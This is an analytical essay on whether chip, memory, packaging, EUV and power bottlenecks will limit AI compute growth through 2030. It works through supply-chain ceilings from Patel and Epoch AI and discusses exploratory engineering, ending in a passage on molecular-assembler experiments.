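# Forecasting whether AI's scale-up bottlenecks can be overcome, and what historical analogies add

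## What a bottleneck forecast claims

AI companies have improved their systems partly by using more computing power each year. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that computers perform to train the model. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate that more chips account for about 40% of the growth in the size of training runs, longer training for about a third, and better chips for the rest.

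The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same work. Four more years of 2.5-fold growth would bring the capacity sold each year to roughly 40 times its present level. Forecasters disagree about whether chip factories, power grids and investors can keep up. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that shortages of data or energy could slow AI progress before 2030, but they also find continued growth and even sharp acceleration plausible.

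A bottleneck forecast is a claim that the supply of some input, such as memory or electricity, will or will not keep total output from reaching a given level by a given date. To judge one, a reader needs to know roughly how the supply chain fits together and exactly what the forecaster is claiming.

### From lithography to a powered data center

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading designs, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard model at about 65 machines in 2026. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028, which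 would bring capacity to about 110. Part of the gain comes from faster work in existing halls. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML is cutting the build time of a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. New halls take longer, and the first phase of an expansion in Eindhoven will not open before 2029, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*.

TSMC uses these tools in its factories, or fabs, to pattern silicon wafers, which it then cuts into individual dies. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output (transcript in TSMC, 2026). He was answering a question about a would-be competitor, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's own schedule supports his estimate. It had finished building its second Arizona fab by January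 2026, and volume production there is due to start in the third quarter of 2027 (Observer, *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges*, 2026), at least a year and a half after the building was finished.

A processor die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They can make more by converting lines that make ordinary memory, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, according to Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle*. To expand further, they need new production lines, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

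TSMC then joins the processor and memory dies into one chip, a step called advanced packaging. This stage has expanded much faster than wafer fabrication. Industry estimates that Epoch AI collected put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive. The finished package sits on a substrate, a layered board that connects it to the rest of the machine, and substrate makers expand more slowly. Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced two expansions in September 2026 that are due to start in September 2028 and June 2030, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market’s new bottleneck*.

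Firms such as Foxconn assemble the chips into servers, and cloud companies install the servers in data centers. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 100 megawatts for the chips alone, before cooling. Without that power, the chips go unused. *The bottleneck is never where the hype says it is*, from the newsletter Supply Side AI, puts the wait for a large power transformer at two to four years, though this figure needs a better source. Wei said on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that cloud companies had told him they began planning their power supply five or six years in advance.

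All these are lead times, meaning the time between deciding to build capacity and having it in use. They differ from production time, which is how long it takes to make one chip in a plant already running. Epoch AI estimates that a die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. A forecaster who confuses lead time with production time will think the industry can respond to a shortage in months.

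### The minimum rule

Because every chip needs all of these inputs, extra supply of one cannot make up for a lack of another. The simplest model of this is a minimum:

output = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …, Sₙ/aₙ)

Here S is the supply of an input over some period, and a is the amount of that input needed to produce one unit of output. The input with the smallest ratio S/a is the bottleneck, or binding constraint. Increasing the supply of any other input does not increase output.

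The example below uses a chip that, like Nvidia's Blackwell, needs two processor dies, eight memory stacks and one packaging slot. The monthly supplies are invented. Each cell shows how many chips the supply of that input would allow.

| | Dies | Memory | Packaging | Output | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 300,000 dies, 960,000 stacks, 100,000 slots | 150,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Packaging |
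| Packaging doubles | 150,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 | Memory |
| Memory then grows by half | 150,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | Dies |

Doubling the scarce input raised output by only 20%, because memory, the next tightest input, became the limit. Something similar has happened. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI traces a shortage of packaging in late 2024, then of memory in 2025, and expects the supply of advanced logic wafers to tighten next.

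A forecast about one input therefore gives only an upper limit on output. Showing that packaging could support 200,000 chips a month does not show that anyone will make that many.

Executives and journalists use the word "bottleneck" more loosely. In 2026 cloud companies used it for TSMC's silicon, an investor used it for ASML, and the Korean press used it for substrates. Some of these statements are compatible. EUV tools add to a fab's capacity, so a shortage of them in 2027 mostly limits chip production in later years. But ASML and TSMC disagree about whether tools will be a constraint. ASML's chief executive expects the company's supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, while TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July 2026 that it did not expect equipment to constrain its plans.

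### What loosens the rule

The minimum rule treats supplies and requirements as fixed. That is nearly right over a few months, but producers and buyers can change both over several years.

One way around a bottleneck is substitution. TSMC has converted lines from an older generation of chips (5-nanometer) to make a newer one (3-nanometer). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reports that tight capacity at TSMC is also pushing orders toward other foundries and packaging firms. But substitution takes time as well. Wei says a customer needs two to three years to design a product for a new manufacturing process, and another one to two years to ramp up production.

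Greater efficiency reduces the input needed per unit of output. According to Epoch AI, leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If that continued for four years, the same electricity would support nearly four times as much computing, and a 40-fold rise in computing capacity would take about ten times the power. The input needed per unit can also rise. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 141 on the earlier H200. That is more memory per chip, but not necessarily per unit of computing, because the newer chip also does more computing. A forecaster therefore has to choose whether to measure output in chips or in computing power before comparing requirements.

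When an input has other users, AI companies can get more of it almost at once by outbidding them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the remaining logic dies went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so AI companies could bid for them. Other buyers had so little memory and packaging that higher prices could increase supply only by funding new capacity, which takes the usual lead time. Customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix, and even to buy EUV machines for it.

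Buyers will tolerate a steep rise in the price of an input that makes up little of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that packaging made up 15% of the component cost of an AI chip at the end of 2025, and memory 63%. The 20% increase in packaging prices that TSMC is reportedly considering would therefore add about 3% to the total component cost, while the same increase in memory prices would add almost 13%.

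The strict rule is most reliable for forecasts a year or two ahead about an input that AI companies already buy almost all of. Forecasts for 2030 or 2035 depend heavily on how fast substitution and new investment can ease the bottleneck, and forecasters who agree on current supply can still differ widely on that.

### Four claims about feasibility

"The industry can make ten times as many AI chips by 2030" might mean any of four things. It might mean that no law of nature prevents the expansion. It might mean that the expansion is feasible, in that the industry could achieve it by 2030, given the lead times, if someone paid. It might also mean that the expansion is worth paying for, or that it will probably happen.

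Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk proposes to develop with Tesla and SpaceX, shows how these claims differ. Such a factory is physically possible, since TSMC already runs several. It is harder to judge whether Terafab can be built by a given date. Musk aims for volume production in the second half of 2028 and concedes that the schedule is very uncertain. If work began in the spring of 2026, Wei's figures would give a finished fab between 2028 and 2029 and full output between 2029 and 2031. Musk's date is at the fast end of Wei's range if "volume production" means the first wafers for sale, and earlier than that range if it means full output. Whether the factory is worth its cost depends on chip prices after 2028, which cannot be inferred from a construction schedule. Someone could also think the plant feasible and worthwhile but doubt that it will open on time.

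Suppliers who fear a collapse in demand may build less than they could, so a bottleneck can have little to do with engineering. Asked in January 2026 whether demand for AI was real, Wei said he was "also very nervous about it", since TSMC was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in a year and a misjudgment would be a disaster for the company. He spent months questioning cloud companies about their returns before he was satisfied. ASML now demands down payments large enough to hurt a customer who cancels.

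An ASML investor and an analyst disagree on this point. Han Dieperink, whose firm holds the shares, told Reuters in October 2026 that demand could exceed the company's supply well beyond the current cycle. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, warned that trouble with financing and power for data centers could hurt the company. Both could accept the same estimate of how many machines ASML can build.

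People can also agree on the final probability for different reasons. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that an expansion is feasible by 2030 but sees only a 40% chance that anyone will fund it, while Ben gives each a 60% chance. If funding is enough to carry out a feasible plan, both arrive at 36%. If a government then guarantees the money, Ann's estimate rises to 90% and Ben's to 60%. A single number doesn't show this difference, so it helps to ask which of the four claims a piece of evidence supports.

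### Inside view and outside view

Suppose a family is planning a new kitchen. The builder estimates six weeks, with one to strip the room, two for pipes and wiring, and three for cabinets and counters. This estimate is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case. The family then asks 20 neighbors who have redone their kitchens and learns that 15 finished late and the typical job took ten weeks. A forecast based on the outcomes of similar cases like these is called an outside view. The 20 kitchens are the reference class, and the base rate of lateness is 15 in 20, or 75%.

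The builder knows things that aren't in the neighbors' records, perhaps that the cabinets are already in his workshop. But the records include the burst pipes and missing parts that nobody thinks to put in a plan. A sensible family would start from ten weeks and adjust for what is special about its own job. Choosing which past jobs to compare with is hard. The builder's last four kitchens are more like this one, but four is a small sample. All home renovations in the city would give thousands of cases, but most would be less similar.

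Forecasting AI involves the same difficult choice. The expansion of chip supply resembles earlier fab construction, large building projects in general, and wartime production drives, and these histories suggest different answers.

### The kinds of evidence

Supply-chain calculations apply the minimum rule to real figures and yield ceilings for particular dates. Engineering studies of industries that do not yet exist can show that something is physically possible, and sometimes that it is feasible, but they are weaker evidence about timing. Learning curves describe how unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so they are relevant to what will be worth paying for. Researchers can test learning curves with hindcasts, which make forecasts using only data up to a past date and compare them with what happened next.

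Several kinds of historical evidence can inform a bottleneck forecast. Past demand shocks (sudden large rises in demand, such as those in a war) give an idea of how fast producers can expand when someone pays. Records of large projects provide base rates for delay, overrun and cancellation, which help show how far results fall short of feasible plans. Broader analogies, such as those with railways or earlier technology booms, depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Forecasting experiments and tournaments can indicate how much weight expert judgment deserves. Comparing outcomes with earlier predictions of technical limits, and with forecasts about the AI build-out since 2022, can show whether people who forecast bottlenecks tend to err in one direction.

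## Ceilings calculated from the AI supply chain

To calculate a supply-chain ceiling, a forecaster estimates how much of a scarce input will exist by a given date and how much of it one unit of computing needs, then divides the first by the second. This is the ratio S/a from the minimum rule, with real figures instead of invented ones. The arithmetic is easy, so disputes about a ceiling are nearly always about the estimates.

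Two calculations show how much the inputs matter. Dylan Patel's March 2026 calculation follows a single type of machine through the supply chain. Epoch AI's August 2024 calculation compares four constraints on the largest training run.

### From EUV machines to gigawatts

Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that ASML's EUV machines will become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He measured computing in gigawatts of power drawn by the servers. This excludes cooling and other losses, which add another 20–30%.

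A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, a generation due in late 2026, takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the memory that goes into HBM stacks. Fabs print chips layer by layer, and each exposure of a whole wafer in an EUV machine is one pass. A 3-nanometer wafer has about 70 printed layers, of which 20 need EUV:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

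Patel put the total at about 2 million EUV passes, including the other wafers. If each 5-nanometer wafer also needs at most 20 passes, the 6,000 of them need no more than 120,000. That leaves 780,000 to 900,000 passes for memory, or about five per wafer, so memory takes around two-fifths of the EUV work.

By Patel's figures, a machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes a year

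2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines for each gigawatt of chips made per year

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of finished data center costs about $50 billion.

Patel then estimated how many machines there will be. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300, and he expected ASML to make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 in 2030. If output rises evenly between 2027 and 2030, that adds 430 machines, for a total of 680 to 730. He used 700, and 700 ÷ 3.5 gives a ceiling of 200 GW of AI chips a year.

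For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year, which is about a quarter of the ceiling. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each want about as much, and Elon Musk has spoken of putting 100 GW a year into space. Any one of these amounts would fit under the ceiling, but together they total about 256 GW a year, which exceeds it.

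The 200 GW is also an amount per year, not the total in use. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) calculates from Patel's figures that EUV machines could produce a total of 780 to 870 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, but it forecasts that only about 370 GW will be in use by 2031.

### Which assumption matters most

Patel's steps fit into one formula:

ceiling = machines × wafers per hour × uptime × 8,760 × AI's share ÷ passes per gigawatt

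With his inputs and no rounding, the result is 207 GW a year. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Patel's value | New value | Ceiling (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 207 |
| Machines | 700 | 600 | 177 |
| Machines | 700 | 755 | 223 |
| Machines | 700 | 860 | 254 |
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 98 | 270 |
| Wafers per hour | 75 | 230 | 635 |
| AI's share of EUV capacity | 100% | 50% | 103 |
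| AI's share of EUV capacity | 100% | 25% | 52 |
| Passes per gigawatt (memory needs half as many) | 2 million | 1.6 million | 257 |
| Passes per gigawatt (chips draw twice the power) | 2 million | 1 million | 414 |

The number of machines makes little difference to the ceiling. Patel's total of 700 includes machines delivered during 2030, although ASML needs months to reassemble and test each one at the customer's site. Leaving out that year's deliveries gives about 600. ASML's newer plans imply higher totals, with about 85 machines made in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If output then stayed at 110 a year, the 2030 total would be about 755, and if it kept growing 30% a year, about 860. Even 860 machines would raise the ceiling by less than a quarter, because more than half of Patel's 700 should exist by the end of 2027.

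Throughput could matter far more. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, about three times the 75 Patel assumes, and its next at 260, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The dose, the amount of light energy that reaches the wafer, probably explains part of the gap. A higher dose takes longer to deliver, and SemiAnalysis has accused ASML of overstating throughput by misrepresenting the dose. The ceiling of 635 GW implied by 230 wafers an hour is therefore unrealistic, but machines are getting faster, and Patel said he was ignoring those gains for simplicity. ASML (2025) told investors that its newer model's higher productivity would let it deliver 30% more EUV capacity with about as many machines as the year before. The same improvement across all machines would raise Patel's figure to 98 wafers an hour and his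 ceiling to 270 GW.

The next input, AI's share of EUV capacity, can only lower the result, because Patel assumed that AI would get all of it. He said plainly that it won't. Epoch AI put AI's share of advanced logic dies at only about 12% in 2025, though high prices can push that share up quickly. Patel expects expensive memory to cut smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027, which would free memory for AI. But even half of all EUV capacity would be a very large increase for AI, and it would give a ceiling of only about 100 GW. Europe 2031 also calculates a ceiling for a 50% share, and gets a total of 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031. Its own forecast implies about 340 GW of new chips, so halving AI's share brings a ceiling that had been well above the forecast close to binding.

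The effect of chip design is harder to judge because it changes how much computing a gigawatt provides. Patel says AI chips now draw about one watt per square millimeter of silicon and that better cooling could allow two, perhaps for only 20% more performance. A gigawatt would then need half as many wafers, so the ceiling would double to 414 GW, but total computing would rise by only that 20%. Gains in energy efficiency have the opposite effect, since they let each gigawatt do more computing. Ceilings meant to show how much AI companies can compute should be converted into H100-equivalents before they are compared.

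Of these inputs, I think AI's share is the most important uncertainty about 2030. Throughput estimates differ more, by a factor of three, but mostly over how fast machines run today, which a chipmaker could settle from its own records. With 755 machines, 98 wafers an hour and a 50% share, the ceiling is about 146 GW a year. That is well below Patel's 200 GW but about seven times the 20 GW he expects the United States to add in 2026.

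### Epoch AI's four constraints

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and six more years of that growth would produce a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI asked whether power, chips, data or latency (unavoidable delays within a training run) would prevent a run that large. The table gives its 80% intervals, the ranges it thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

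| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Does not depend on a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It judged that power was the input most likely to run short first, followed by chips. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

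**The power a run would need.** Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once servers, networking and cooling are included, so the run needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long:

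5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208

208 × 27 megawatts ≈ 5.6 GW, or roughly 6 GW

The power estimate depends heavily on how long training runs are assumed to last. If they stayed as long as Llama's 72 days, the same computing would need about 17 GW.

Epoch AI used industry forecasts to estimate how much power a developer could get for one training run in 2030. It put the capacity of US data centers at about 40 GW in 2024. Utilities, Goldman Sachs and the Electric Power Research Institute expected this to grow by around 15% a year, which would bring it to about 90 GW by 2030. Epoch AI subtracted 60 GW for uses other than AI, leaving 30 GW. It then assumed that the largest company would have a third of this and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives about 8 GW.

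So the central estimate of supply was only a third above the 6 GW needed. It was also sensitive to the assumed growth rate, because it came from subtracting one large number from another. With everything else unchanged, the largest run would get about 3 GW if growth were 10% a year instead of 15%, and over 15 GW if it were 20%.

**Chips.** A six-month training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated from several industry figures that chip production could grow by 30% to 100% a year. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to rise 50% a year, which Epoch AI reduced to 35% growth in the number of chips after allowing for price increases. AMD's forecast implied about 60%, and TSMC's packaging capacity had been growing by 30% to 100% a year. Over six years, the low end of Epoch AI's range multiplies production about fivefold and the high end 64-fold,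 which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the chip estimate. Its middle estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

**Data.** Models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimated that the public web held about 500 trillion of them and that images, audio and video might triple the supply. It used a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, which calls for 20 tokens of data per model parameter. Since training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest run grows with the square of the data:

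FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

For 500 trillion tokens this gives about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The estimate for data is very wide, partly because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a tenfold uncertainty about tokens becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about the run's compute. It is also wide because nobody knows how much text an image is worth. Epoch AI's guesses ran from 2 to 290 tokens per image. Epoch left out AI-generated data, which could raise the limit a great deal.

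Latency limits how much training fits into a few months, however many chips a company owns. A model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time because signals have to pass between chips at every layer of the model. Making batches larger reduces the number needed, but beyond a certain size the reduction is small. Epoch AI found that the limit was well above 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

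### The 2025 updates

In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Epoch now expected training runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, because developers don't want a model to be outdated before it is finished. Shorter runs need more power for the same amount of computing, so the top of the new range is close to the 17 GW that the 2024 calculation gives if runs don't lengthen at all.

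The new range is a forecast of demand, and Epoch AI said it had not modeled supply limits in detail, so the range doesn't establish that 16 GW will be available. But it suggests that the earlier figure of 6 GW was toward the low end of what a developer would need.

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolated from past trends that the largest training run by 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP and draw about 10 GW. It assumed that growth would continue unless there was a clear reason for it to stop, and found no such reason before 2030. This approach puts the burden of proof on skeptics, whereas the 2024 study tried to estimate how much of each input would be available. *AI in 2030* acknowledged that runs beyond a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by 2030, but described some workarounds, such as off-grid gas plants and training across several sites.

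### When plans stand in for limits

The most serious weakness of these calculations is that suppliers' plans depend on how much they expect to sell. TSMC's 50% was a forecast of customer demand, so it is weak evidence of how much TSMC could build. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had used forecasts of actual power growth to estimate feasible growth, and it called the result "arguably conservative". Such forecasts can change quickly. Epoch AI's study cites the utility Georgia Power, which said in 2022 that it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier, because of new data centers and factories.

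ASML's plans have changed quickly too. In March 2026 Patel thought even a very aggressive expansion would bring output to only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. By October, ASML was planning to reach that level in 2028 and looking for ways to make more. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* says customers' down payments gave ASML the confidence to expand. Euronext reports that customers have booked nearly all of the enlarged capacity through 2027. So part of what looked like a physical limit in March was caution about demand.

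Patel anticipated this objection. He agrees that ASML and its suppliers have not tried to expand as fast as they could, because they don't believe demand will be so high, but he argues that they would struggle even if they tried. An EUV machine has four main parts. The light source, from San Diego, produces light by hitting droplets of tin three times with a laser. A stage made in Connecticut moves the mask that carries the chip's pattern, while another stage moves the wafer in the opposite direction. Both accelerate at about 9 g and stay aligned to within nanometers. The fourth part is the optics, made by the German firm Carl Zeiss. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, so making 60 machines a year takes over 1,000. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work, and says they are too specialized for the company to train more of them quickly. More than 10,000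 suppliers contribute to the machine.

I find this convincing for the next few years, and ASML's schedule supports it. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the company must rely on faster machines and upgrades to old ones until its Eindhoven expansion begins to open in 2029. Patel could also underestimate ASML's output and still be close for 2030, since the larger plans raise his ceiling by 8% if output levels off after 2028. The argument is much weaker for 2035, because ASML and Zeiss will have had time to build new halls and train staff.

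### Missing inputs and new workarounds

A ceiling also depends on which inputs the forecaster thought to include. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It saw packaging and memory as the main limits on chips, and expected enough wafers for the growth it projected. Patel instead thinks the main limit in 2026 and 2027 is a lack of finished fab space, followed by a lack of EUV machines.

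Patel calls labor a huge constraint on building data centers, although it is on neither his list of EUV inputs nor Epoch AI's list of four constraints. His interviewer noted that about 5,000 people had worked on a 1.2 GW site in Texas. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take over 400,000 workers, while the United States has around 800,000 electricians. Patel expects builders to get around this by assembling whole sections of data centers in Asian factories and shipping them in.

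If the calculation leaves out an input that runs out before the others, the ceiling will be too high, but it is still a valid upper limit. Leaving out a workaround is more damaging because it makes the ceiling too low, so output may exceed it. This has been a particular problem for forecasts about power.

Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that power would not exceed the levels utilities and analysts expected, citing slow grid connections and transmission lines that take about ten years to build. Patel thinks power will not be the main limit, because companies can generate it on site. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generators, and builders are also using ship engines, fuel cells and solar panels with batteries. He also says the US grid has about 20% spare capacity outside a few peak hours a year. Data centers could use it if batteries or backup plants covered the peaks and regulators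 agreed. Epoch and Patel disagree about how quickly companies can get generators, permits and electricians. Neither thinks cost is the obstacle, and Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

Chipmakers may also be able to work around EUV, because older 7-nanometer fabs can print chips without it. The interviewer suggested that these fabs might add 50 or 100 GW. Patel replied that the older chips would be much worse than their raw speed suggests, because AI models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. As evidence, he said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run two recent Chinese models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips in some conditions. But he also said that Blackwell and Hopper use the same manufacturing process. This partly supports the interviewer, because it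 shows that better design can make chips much faster without finer printing. Patel accepts that some of these improvements would work on 7-nanometer chips, and that companies might use the old fabs if they were desperate enough for computing power.

Manufacturers also hope to stack memory cells vertically, in a design called 3D DRAM, which would store many more bits per EUV pass. If memory needed half as many passes, Patel's ceiling would rise to about 257 GW. He expects 3D DRAM at the end of the decade or early in the next, and fabs would need extensive refitting, so it is unlikely to make much difference by 2030.

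### Where the numbers come from

SemiAnalysis sells data on chip factories and data centers, so it gains when investors believe that supply chains will decide who wins in AI. That gives it a reason to make bottlenecks sound important. It also has a reason to be accurate, since its customers will notice if it is often wrong. I don't see a clear incentive to make the 200 GW figure too high or too low. The larger problem is that outsiders can't check much of the evidence, such as the firm's records of generator orders.

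*AI in 2030* raises a similar question, because Google DeepMind commissioned it. Epoch AI says the conclusions are its own, and it shows its data and reasoning, so a skeptical reader can at least redo the extrapolations.

The forecasts are also not fully independent. Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's figures on data centers in 2024 and thanked Patel for his help, and Europe 2031 took its EUV ceiling from him. If all three agree that computing can grow severalfold by 2030, that is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations. Anyone can check the number of machines against ASML's published production plans. The figure of 75 wafers an hour most needs a second source, because it is a third of the manufacturer's rating and the best explanation for the difference comes from Patel's own firm.

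## Engineering studies of industries that do not exist yet

Patel's ceiling for AI chips starts from machines that ASML already sells. A technology that nobody has built has no production plans to count, so some researchers design it on paper and calculate whether it would work. The engineer K. Eric Drexler named this exploratory engineering. The researcher fixes a design, checks it against well-tested physics with generous margins for error, and estimates the materials, energy and time needed to build it. Wormholes don't meet the standard in *Theoretical Applied Science* because the physics behind them is too new.

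Epoch AI called for more of this work in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It argued that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposed three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, for example a space probe that copies itself from local materials.
2. State what the AI can do, for example that each copy can replace any remote worker and runs on one H100.
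3. Estimate how long such AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

To show that the method can work, Epoch AI pointed to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 used an equation for the speed a rocket can reach:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass without fuel)

Because of the logarithm, a rocket with a slower exhaust needs far more fuel. To reach 8 km/s, about the speed of a low orbit, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 km/s must weigh 7.4 times as much at launch as it does empty. At 1 km/s the ratio is almost 3,000. Forty-one years before a rocket first reached space, Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels could get one there and that gunpowder could not. Engineers later reached orbit with much better solid fuels, so his negative result applied only to the fuels he knew.

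Epoch AI's other example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years early when he proposed using three satellites, each above a fixed point on the equator, to relay calls and broadcasts around the world. Epoch AI concedes that it chose both cases to make its point, and that the method might look much worse if someone could count the failures. Both cases also rested on simple mechanics, and forecasting has been harder in chemistry.

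### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Drexler wanted to build molecular assemblers, devices that hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he worked out the physics of desktop factories that could make large products this way, including more factories.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. He said that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom involved, that there would be no room for so many "fingers", and that the fingers would stick to the atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters in which the two men then debated the question.

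Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbors, so a machine only has to position the molecule. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would also prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected such machines to perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches a bit.

Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path through many dimensions, and a robot arm controls only a few. Guiding them would take something like an enzyme, which needs a liquid, and chemistry in water cannot make silicon or steel. Drexler proposed correcting a wrong reaction by changing the positions, the molecules or the groups of atoms next to them. Smalley thought the combinations that worked would make "a very, very short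 list".

The claim about water was the weakest part of his case. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, pointed out in *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial* that researchers had been publishing work on enzymes outside water for almost two decades. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since run experiments without any liquid.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues stood molecules, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip, on a silicon surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They took a flat silicon chip coated with hydrogen and removed the hydrogen at the target sites. They then lowered the chip until the carbon bonded to it, and pulled it away with the pair attached. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and the team placed nine pairs in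 the shape of an X.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, the same kind of molecule delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. So Smalley was right that pushing molecules together often gives the wrong reaction. But Drexler's remedy worked. Preparing the surface raised the success rate to 93%, and a molecule redesigned to remove silicon atoms did so in all 163 attempts.

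Reliability is still far from Drexler's target. One pattern of eight carbon atoms took four transfers, each with a success rate between 84% and 97%, so the chance of completing all four was about 70%. Even at 97% a step, only about 5% of 100-step sequences would finish without an error. A factory would therefore need much better yields or a way to repair mistakes. The list of working reactions is also short, and most results involve carbon, silicon and hydrogen.

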